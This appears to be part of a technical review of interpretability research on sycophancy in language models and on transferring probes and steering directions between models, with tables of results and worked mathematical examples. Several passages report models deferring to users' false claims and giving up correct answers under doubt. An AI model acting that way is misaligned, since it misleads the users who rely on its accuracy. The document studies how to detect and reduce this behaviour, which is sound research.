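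Other heads appear to help a model resist a false claim. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) identified heads that responded both to false statements and to users' false beliefs. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%). In the tracing experiments, by contrast, silencing the heads that carried the user's belief lowered sycophancy. The results come from different models and prompts, but they suggest that evidence against a claim and information about who holds it can affect the answer through different components.

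Steering can also make a model more truthful without making it much more resistant to doubt. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B questions and then expressed doubt about its answers. Steering along a truth direction from earlier research improved both its first and second answers, but hardly changed how often it abandoned a correct one. Steering selected heads along a sycophancy direction lowered that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%. The probe weights for the two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. A probe on the full hidden state was 99.6% accurate, but the rate was still 41.2% after steering along the residual-stream probe direction.

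False claims can influence a model even when they don't come from the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four frontier models followed false claims from apparently reliable sources more often than unsupported claims from users. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' claims much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%). But it also adopted claims from reliable sources less often (27% against 98%), even though half of the claims in this comparison were correct. In open models, removing weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. An intervention against sycophancy can therefore also reduce useful updating and agreement with true claims.

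### Do facts and opinions share a direction?

Most of these experiments use "opinion" to mean a user's belief about a factual question. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared factual claims with contested opinions more directly in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote conversations in which an assistant corrected or challenged the user, and the user then objected. They recorded whether the model gave way in its next reply, and fitted a probe and a steering direction for each kind of conversation.

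The table compares directions fitted on the same kind of conversation with those fitted on the other kind. The steering columns give the range over which sycophancy changed, in percentage points.

| Model and topic | AUROC, same kind | AUROC, other kind | AUROC, words only | Steering, same kind | Steering, other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 68 | 64 |
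| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 59 | 19 |

The two steering directions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama, so whether they are shared seems to depend on the model. However, both of Gemma's directions might partly represent phrases such as "You're absolutely right", because the researchers took the hidden states at the end of the reply, and a classifier that saw only the words did almost as well as the probes in Gemma. Testing the word classifier on the other kind of conversation would help show how much the probes' transfer depends on wording. That test would not fully explain the steering results, although steering toward such phrases could also make replies look more sycophantic.

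Pandey found less overlap between facts and opinions. Many of the same attention heads responded to both, but the directions for facts and opinions were nearly at right angles, with absolute cosines below 0.14. Silencing the shared heads had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. The labels may partly explain this difference. Pandey derived the factual sycophancy direction by comparing false user beliefs with true ones, and the opinion direction by comparing agreement with disagreement. In the two-number example, directions for correctness and agreement are at right angles even if the model represents agreement identically for facts and opinions.

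None of these experiments compares the signals within a single answer. Baez and colleagues used separate conversations for facts and opinions, and another model had written the assistant's initial position, so a model that gave way was not necessarily abandoning its own position. A more direct test could use a user message such as "Nuclear power supplies most of France's electricity, and that is a good thing." Researchers could vary the factual claim and the opinion independently, and choose topics so that the opinion sometimes matches the one the model picks when forced to choose.

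Researchers could then fit directions for factual correctness, agreement with the user and agreement with the model's own side at the same layer and token position. Steering along each direction, with strengths chosen to produce equal side effects, would show whether it changes the factual part of the answer, the opinion part or both. If one agreement direction moved both parts toward the user, that would be evidence for a shared signal. If separate directions moved them independently, using one label such as "sycophancy" for both would obscure an important difference.

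## Comparing representations across models

Baez and colleagues compared two sycophancy directions within each model and found a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. A cosine between a direction from Gemma and one from Llama would be meaningless, so researchers need another way to test whether two models represent a concept similarly.

### What two models have in common

Directions from two different models can't be compared number by number. A hidden state has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so one cannot compute a dot product between them. Even if the sizes were equal, there would be no reason for the 17th number in one model to correspond to the 17th in the other, because training starts from random weights and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. One could reorder the 4,096 numbers in Llama's hidden states, and its weights to match, without changing any output.

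Distances between hidden states don't depend on the order in which a model arranges their coordinates, so researchers can check whether two models both place a statement about Riga closer to a statement about Surat than to a recipe. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that independently trained models converge on similar representations because they all learn about the same world.

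Similar distances between texts in two models don't show that the models represent a particular concept in the same way. The distances mostly reflect whatever varies most between texts, and truth may be a small part of that variation. Sadeghi and Becker add that a match between two models might hold for reading a concept but not for changing it. They therefore transfer a direction from one model to another and test whether it still works there, either as a probe or for steering.

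### Models with a common ancestor

Developers often train an existing model further, for example to follow instructions or accept images. The new model inherits the old one's layers and attention heads, so the two can be compared directly. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared such models head by head. They gave each model a context, a question and an answer that was either faithful to the context or made up. For each attention head, they fitted a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and called the probe's accuracy the head's truth score.

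Attention heads that scored well in a base model also tended to score well in models built on it. The correlation was 0.77–0.98 when the researchers used comparable data for both models. With different data, it was still 0.51–0.64 between Vicuna-7B and two image models built on it. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, it was only 0.04–0.08. Further training had barely changed the attention weights, which probably explains why related models had similar scores.

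The fifth head in a given layer of Vicuna does not necessarily correspond to the fifth head in the same layer of Mistral, so the two models could represent truthfulness similarly despite the low correlation. Choi and colleagues rotated one model's probe weights to match the other's, and the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31. This rotation can correct for different coordinates inside the heads, but it still pairs heads by position, so it would miss heads that have the same function but different positions.

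They also amplified the output of heads with high truth scores. When the scores came from the base models, three of four image models mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of such objects fell from 7.0% to 5.4%.

A test on text is harder to interpret. Using scores from LLaMA2-7B raised Vicuna's accuracy at judging answers from 38.9% to 48.5% and its hit rate from 9% to 69%. These figures imply that its false-alarm rate also rose, from about 32% to 72%. The main change was therefore that Vicuna gave one of the two answers much more often. Its d′ rose from about −0.8 to −0.1, or from worse than chance to roughly chance.

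### Fitting a map between unrelated models

For models without a common ancestor, researchers fit a transfer map. They run the same texts through models A and B and save a pair of hidden states for each text, h_A and h_B. They then look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

Sadeghi and Becker used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut off halfway. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers cut at the end of a word so that the last token ends at the same place in both models. The sentences have no labels for truth or sentiment. A direction carried from one model to the other can therefore work only if both models represent the concept along directions that already correspond on ordinary text.

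Ridge regression chooses M and b to minimize

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The penalty α keeps the map from fitting noise, and the researchers chose it by how well the map predicted hidden states for other sentences.

The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only a rotation or reflection, so it cannot stretch some directions and shrink others. It starts by subtracting each model's average hidden state. The next step is to compute the matrix C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ, which records how the numbers in the two models vary together, and to factor it as C = USVᵀ. U and V contain directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and S contains only scale factors. Dropping the scale factors gives the map

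Q = UVᵀ.

If the models have hidden states of different sizes, Q preserves lengths and angles only for as many dimensions as the smaller one has.

### A push goes forward and a probe goes back

A steering direction and a probe convert differently when the coordinates of the hidden state change. Switching units from meters to centimeters shows the difference. A step of 2 meters becomes 200 centimeters, which multiplies the number by 100, but a price of 5 dollars per meter becomes 0.05 dollars per centimeter, which divides it by 100. A steering direction converts like the step, and a probe converts like the price because its weights give an amount of score per unit of hidden state.

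To carry a steering direction δ from A to B, compare where the map sends a hidden state with and without the push:

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ.

The offset cancels, so the steering direction in B is Mδ.

A probe w gives the score w · h_A in model A. Model B has only h_B, so one first has to estimate h_A from it, which takes a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting this into the score gives

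w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c.

The probe in B is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N. The constant w · c shifts every score equally, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that a text's hidden state is (a, b) in model A and (a − b, b) in model B. M maps A's state to B's, and N maps (x, y) to (x + y, y), which recovers A's state exactly. Suppose also that the probe (1, 1) perfectly separates true from false statements in model A. The probe law converts this probe to (1, 2) for model B, whereas the steering law would give (0, 1).

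| Statement | State in A | State in B | Score in A, (1, 1) | Score in B, probe law, (1, 2) | Score in B, steering law, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the wrong law, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5, although the two models contain exactly the same information.

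The mean difference in A is (1, 0). The steering law leaves it unchanged, while the probe law would turn it into (1, 1). Suppose B's later layers compute the evidence for "True" as x − y. Adding (1, 0) raises this evidence by 1, which is also the average gap between true and false statements in B. Adding (1, 1) raises x and y equally, so the evidence stays the same.

A rotation is a special case. Its transpose undoes it, so Nᵀ equals M and the two laws give the same direction.

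### Earlier transfers of steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker took both laws from Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 transferred probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes from the same family. Chen and colleagues trained the two maps together so that each would undo the other. But they tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results do not show which transfers better.

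Also in 2025, Bello and colleagues proposed a "linear representation transferability hypothesis" and used steering vectors from small models to steer larger ones. According to Sadeghi and Becker, researchers have transferred steering vectors between model families as well as between sizes. They judged the vectors by the behavior they produced in the new model. A vector can pass this test and still be much weaker than one computed in the new model.

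### Carried probes keep more than carried pushes

Sadeghi and Becker measured that loss for truthfulness and sentiment. They carried directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which gives six ordered pairs for each concept, and compared each carried direction with the target model's own. For probes, they used a regularized discriminant close to the best detector and computed

share kept = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5).

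If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe has 0.90, the share is 0.40/0.46, or 87%, after subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each. The steering comparison divided the effect of the carried mean difference by the effect of the target's own mean difference, with both at the same level of side effects.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, push | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, push |
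|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probe kept a larger share than the push in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The researchers had decided in advance to count a direction as strongly shared at 80% or more and weakly shared below 50%. By this rule, the truthfulness directions were shared from Llama to Gemma only for probing, and the sentiment directions were shared from Llama and Gemma to Qwen for both probing and pushing. The other nine comparisons were inconclusive because the push kept between 50% and 80%.

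The percentages also somewhat overstate how well the carried probes performed, because an AUROC near its maximum of 1 hardly changes when a probe gets moderately worse. When the scores are converted to d′, the carried probes kept 65–79%, which was still more than the push kept in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness. The comparisons are not independent, since they all involve the same three models and an oddity in one model affects several of them.

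The choice of transfer law mattered about as much as the two-number example suggests. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering law kept between −10% and 17% of their performance above chance. In all 12 comparisons, directions carried by the steering law steered models more strongly than those carried by the probe law. Gemma's mean difference had almost no effect in the other models when carried by the probe law, but when carried by the steering law it had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences.

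A direction carried over from another model can work even if it does not resemble the target model's own direction. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet produced 72% and 70% of its effect. The cosines alone would have led a reader to conclude that the models do not share a sentiment direction. Gemma's mean difference detects sentiment poorly, which suggests that most of its length has little to do with sentiment. The carried directions differed from that part but were more closely aligned with Gemma's regularized discriminants.

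### A closer fit does not make a better probe

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) found that fitting a more accurate map between models can make probes transfer worse. The study used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gives 30 ordered pairs, and fitted maps on up to 20,000 unlabeled sentences. It tested probes for truthfulness, two kinds of harmful request, and the difficulty of math problems.

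The table shows the results with 20,000 sentences, averaged over the four tasks. The fit is the share of the variation in hidden states that the map predicts for new sentences. The cosine compares the carried probe with the target model's own probe.

| Map | Fit | AUROC of carried probe | Cosine with own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with one overall scale factor | 0.41 | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Ridge regression | 0.65 | 0.871 | 0.09 |
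| Kernel ridge regression (nonlinear) | 0.66 | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| Small neural network | 0.63 | 0.852 | 0.07 |

The rotation gives the best probes even though it fits worst. With only 600 sentences, the difference was larger for truthfulness, at 0.81 for the rotation and 0.74 for ridge regression.

Alpman and Altun attribute this to the way flexible maps shrink directions in which neutral text varies little. A simple case shows how. Suppose two numbers are exactly the same in both models, with variances of 100 and 1, and the ridge penalty per text is 10. Ridge regression multiplies each number by its variance divided by the variance plus the penalty:

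100/(100 + 10) = 0.91 and 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09.

This map still predicts 98% of the total variation because almost all of it is in the first number. But it changes the probe from (1, 1) to (0.91, 0.09), nearly removing the second number, whereas a rotation would leave the probe unchanged.

Real probes put weight on directions that vary little. In the neutral sentences, the quarter of directions that varied most held 97% of the variation, but about 20% of the truthfulness probe's squared weight was on the other directions. Ridge regression shrank the least variable quarter about seven times as much as the most variable quarter.

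Rotation does not always have an advantage. Sadeghi and Becker also used it to transfer probes, and it did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 comparisons and clearly worse in the other two, which transferred sentiment probes into Gemma.

Alpman and Altun also tested a method that compares geometry and needs no map. It describes each text by its similarity to 600 reference sentences, so the descriptions have the same format in every model. Mean-difference probes fitted on these descriptions, with similarities from every layer, had a median AUROC of 0.71 over the four tasks, against 0.88 for the rotation. The shared geometry was evidently too coarse to replace a map.

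### Which probe to carry

The most accurate probe in one model does not always transfer best to another. Alpman and Altun varied the probe direction from an almost unregularized discriminant to the mean difference. The next table gives the median AUROC for truthfulness of the models' own probes and the transferred probes in the first 12 model pairs they tested. The regularization scale runs from 0 for the pure discriminant to 1 for the mean difference.

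| Regularization | Own probe | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.602 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.739 |
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| 1 (mean difference) | 0.873 | 0.824 |

As regularization rose from 0.9 to 1, the models' own probes got worse while probes transferred from other models improved slightly, again probably because low-variance directions matched much less well between models than high-variance ones. Discriminants also depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Those fitted to separate halves of the truthfulness data had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 at a regularization of 0.3, compared with 0.95 for mean differences. Anything a discriminant learns from chance features of one model's training examples is unlikely to have a counterpart in another model.

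Sadeghi and Becker found an exception in Gemma-3-12B, whose mean difference was a poor probe even in its own model and had an AUROC of only 0.52–0.58 when applied to the other models. The mean difference detected truthfulness well in the newer Gemma models that Alpman and Altun studied. It is therefore worth checking that a mean difference works in its own model before applying it to others.

Probes carried from one model to another also need a new threshold. Alpman and Altun set a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. On a different kind of harmless prompt, the rate was 31% for the carried probes and 27% for the models' own probes, so most of the excess came from the change of text rather than the change of model. Resetting the threshold on that kind of prompt brought the carried probes' rate back to 5%, and they still caught 81% of harmful prompts.

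### How much of the loss comes from the map

A direction carried from one model to another can lose its effect because the models differ or because the map between them is poor. Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted 48–70% of the variation in representations of new neutral text, but only 13–26% for the truthfulness texts and 23–47% for the sentiment texts. Sentiment directions also kept more of their effect than truthfulness directions, as one would expect if poor maps caused the loss.

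Within each concept, however, a map's fit predicts little about how much of a push's effect survives the transfer. For truthfulness, the two maps into Gemma fitted best, but the pushes carried by them kept the least of their effect. The maps may still be responsible for the loss, because a map can fit closely overall and still greatly shrink the directions that matter.

There is direct evidence that the map causes much of the loss for probes. When Alpman and Altun fitted the rotation on 600 general sentences, carried truthfulness probes had a median AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.865 for the models' own probes. They then fitted it on unlabeled questions and answers of the same kind as the test material, but with no shared questions, and the carried probes reached 0.857. The models had not changed, so most of the original gap must have come from the text used to fit the map. Part of the improvement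 may reflect the shared question-and-answer format rather than truthfulness.

Neither study includes a comparable test for steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered only with ridge maps, not with the rotation, and the ridge maps could have shrunk the useful part of a mean difference just as they shrink a probe. Alpman and Altun limited their study to probes because their preliminary attempts to write rotated hidden states or weights back into a model had failed their own criteria. This hints that rotation alone would not make steering work, but they report no results that show how badly the attempts failed.

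Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the steering comparison with maps fitted on unlabeled text that resembles the steering prompts. If steering directions then kept as much of their effect after mapping as probes keep of their accuracy, the correspondence between the models would hold for changing truthfulness as well as for reading it. As a control, researchers could multiply all of one model's hidden states by a random invertible matrix, fit a map from the original states to the transformed ones using the same number of texts, and carry a direction across. Any loss would come from the fitting, because the two sets of states would differ only by that matrix.

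### When each model has its own labels

Unlike the truth of a statement, whether a model gives in to a user depends on the model. A probe can therefore transfer perfectly from one model to another and still make wrong predictions. Alpman and Altun tested this with four models and 32 claims, labeling each prompt by whether the model switched its answer to the one the user suggested.

Transferred probes did worse here than on truthfulness. Across all test prompts, mean-difference probes had an AUROC of 0.78 in their own model and 0.71 after transfer, so they kept about 74% of their performance above chance, compared with 86% for truthfulness. The AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, so they kept about 39%, compared with about 57% for truthfulness.

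The models often disagreed about when to defer. Two models behaved alike on 70% of prompts where the user's suggestion went against what both would otherwise have answered. Much of this agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's behavior would therefore be right about another model on 70% of these prompts.

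To separate disagreement between the models from a failure of transfer, the researchers added an intermediate step. They ran the probe in its original model, without a map, and scored it against the other model's behavior. These are the average AUROCs on the same prompts.

| Where the probe runs | Whose behavior it predicts | Mean difference | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 0.913 | 0.907 |
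| Original model | Target model | 0.800 | 0.715 |
| Target model, after transfer | Target model | 0.798 | 0.527 |

For the mean difference, nearly all of the drop occurs before the transfer, so it comes from the labels. For the logistic probe, about half comes from the labels and half from the transfer. These shares depend on which prompts are included. Across all prompts, including those where the user's suggestion matched the model's own answer, the labels accounted for only 31% of the mean difference's drop.

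The carried mean difference also predicted the target's behavior no better than the original model's hidden states did. If it reflected the target's own tendency to defer, one might expect it to do better. It may instead reflect features of a prompt that make deference likely in general, such as an unfamiliar claim. This reading is tentative because there were only 32 claims.

Disagreement over labels does not always hurt a transferred probe so much. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for "unknown" between models, counting a PopQA question as unknown if the model never answered it correctly in six attempts. The models agreed moderately on which questions were unknown (kappas of 0.56–0.65), but transferred probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance when scored against the target model's own labels. Obscure questions are probably hard for all three models, so a probe that detects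 obscurity would work in each of them. Steering again transferred less well than probing, and pushing toward "unknown" with a transferred direction produced 30–79% of the gain in abstentions on uncertain errors that the target's own direction produced.

### What this implies for opinions

These studies did not test whether opinion directions transfer between models, but their results suggest that directions for some kinds of opinion might. A senator's voting record and a group's survey answers, like the truth of a statement, don't depend on which model reads the text, so probes for them could plausibly transfer about as well as probes for truthfulness. The model might still not answer as the group does, since even Mistral-7B's own group information had little influence on its survey answers.

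The side a model picks on student debt is more like its tendency to defer. Suppose that model A favors cancellation and model B opposes it, and a user asks each to help defend cancellation. A probe for whether the model agrees with the request should give a high score in A and a low one in B. If a probe carried over from A also gives a high score in B, it may be detecting the content of the request, such as its political leaning, which happened to match agreement in A. Overall accuracy could hide this, because the two explanations predict the same result on every question where the models pick the same side.

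Only the questions on which the models disagree are informative. Researchers could apply the agreement probe from Ministral to Qwen and test it on just the questions where the two pick opposite sides. Pradhan and colleagues already have Qwen's forced choices and hidden states. If the probe's scores followed Qwen's picks, that would be good evidence that the models share a representation of agreement. If they followed Ministral's, the probe would have captured Ministral's opinions instead.

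A steering test would need the same care, because models differ in how much their own position affects their advice. When Pradhan and colleagues steered Muse with its own agreement direction, its replies barely changed, whereas Qwen's reversed. If a direction transferred from another model also failed in Muse, that would be little evidence of whether the models share it, so a failure in Qwen would be much more informative.
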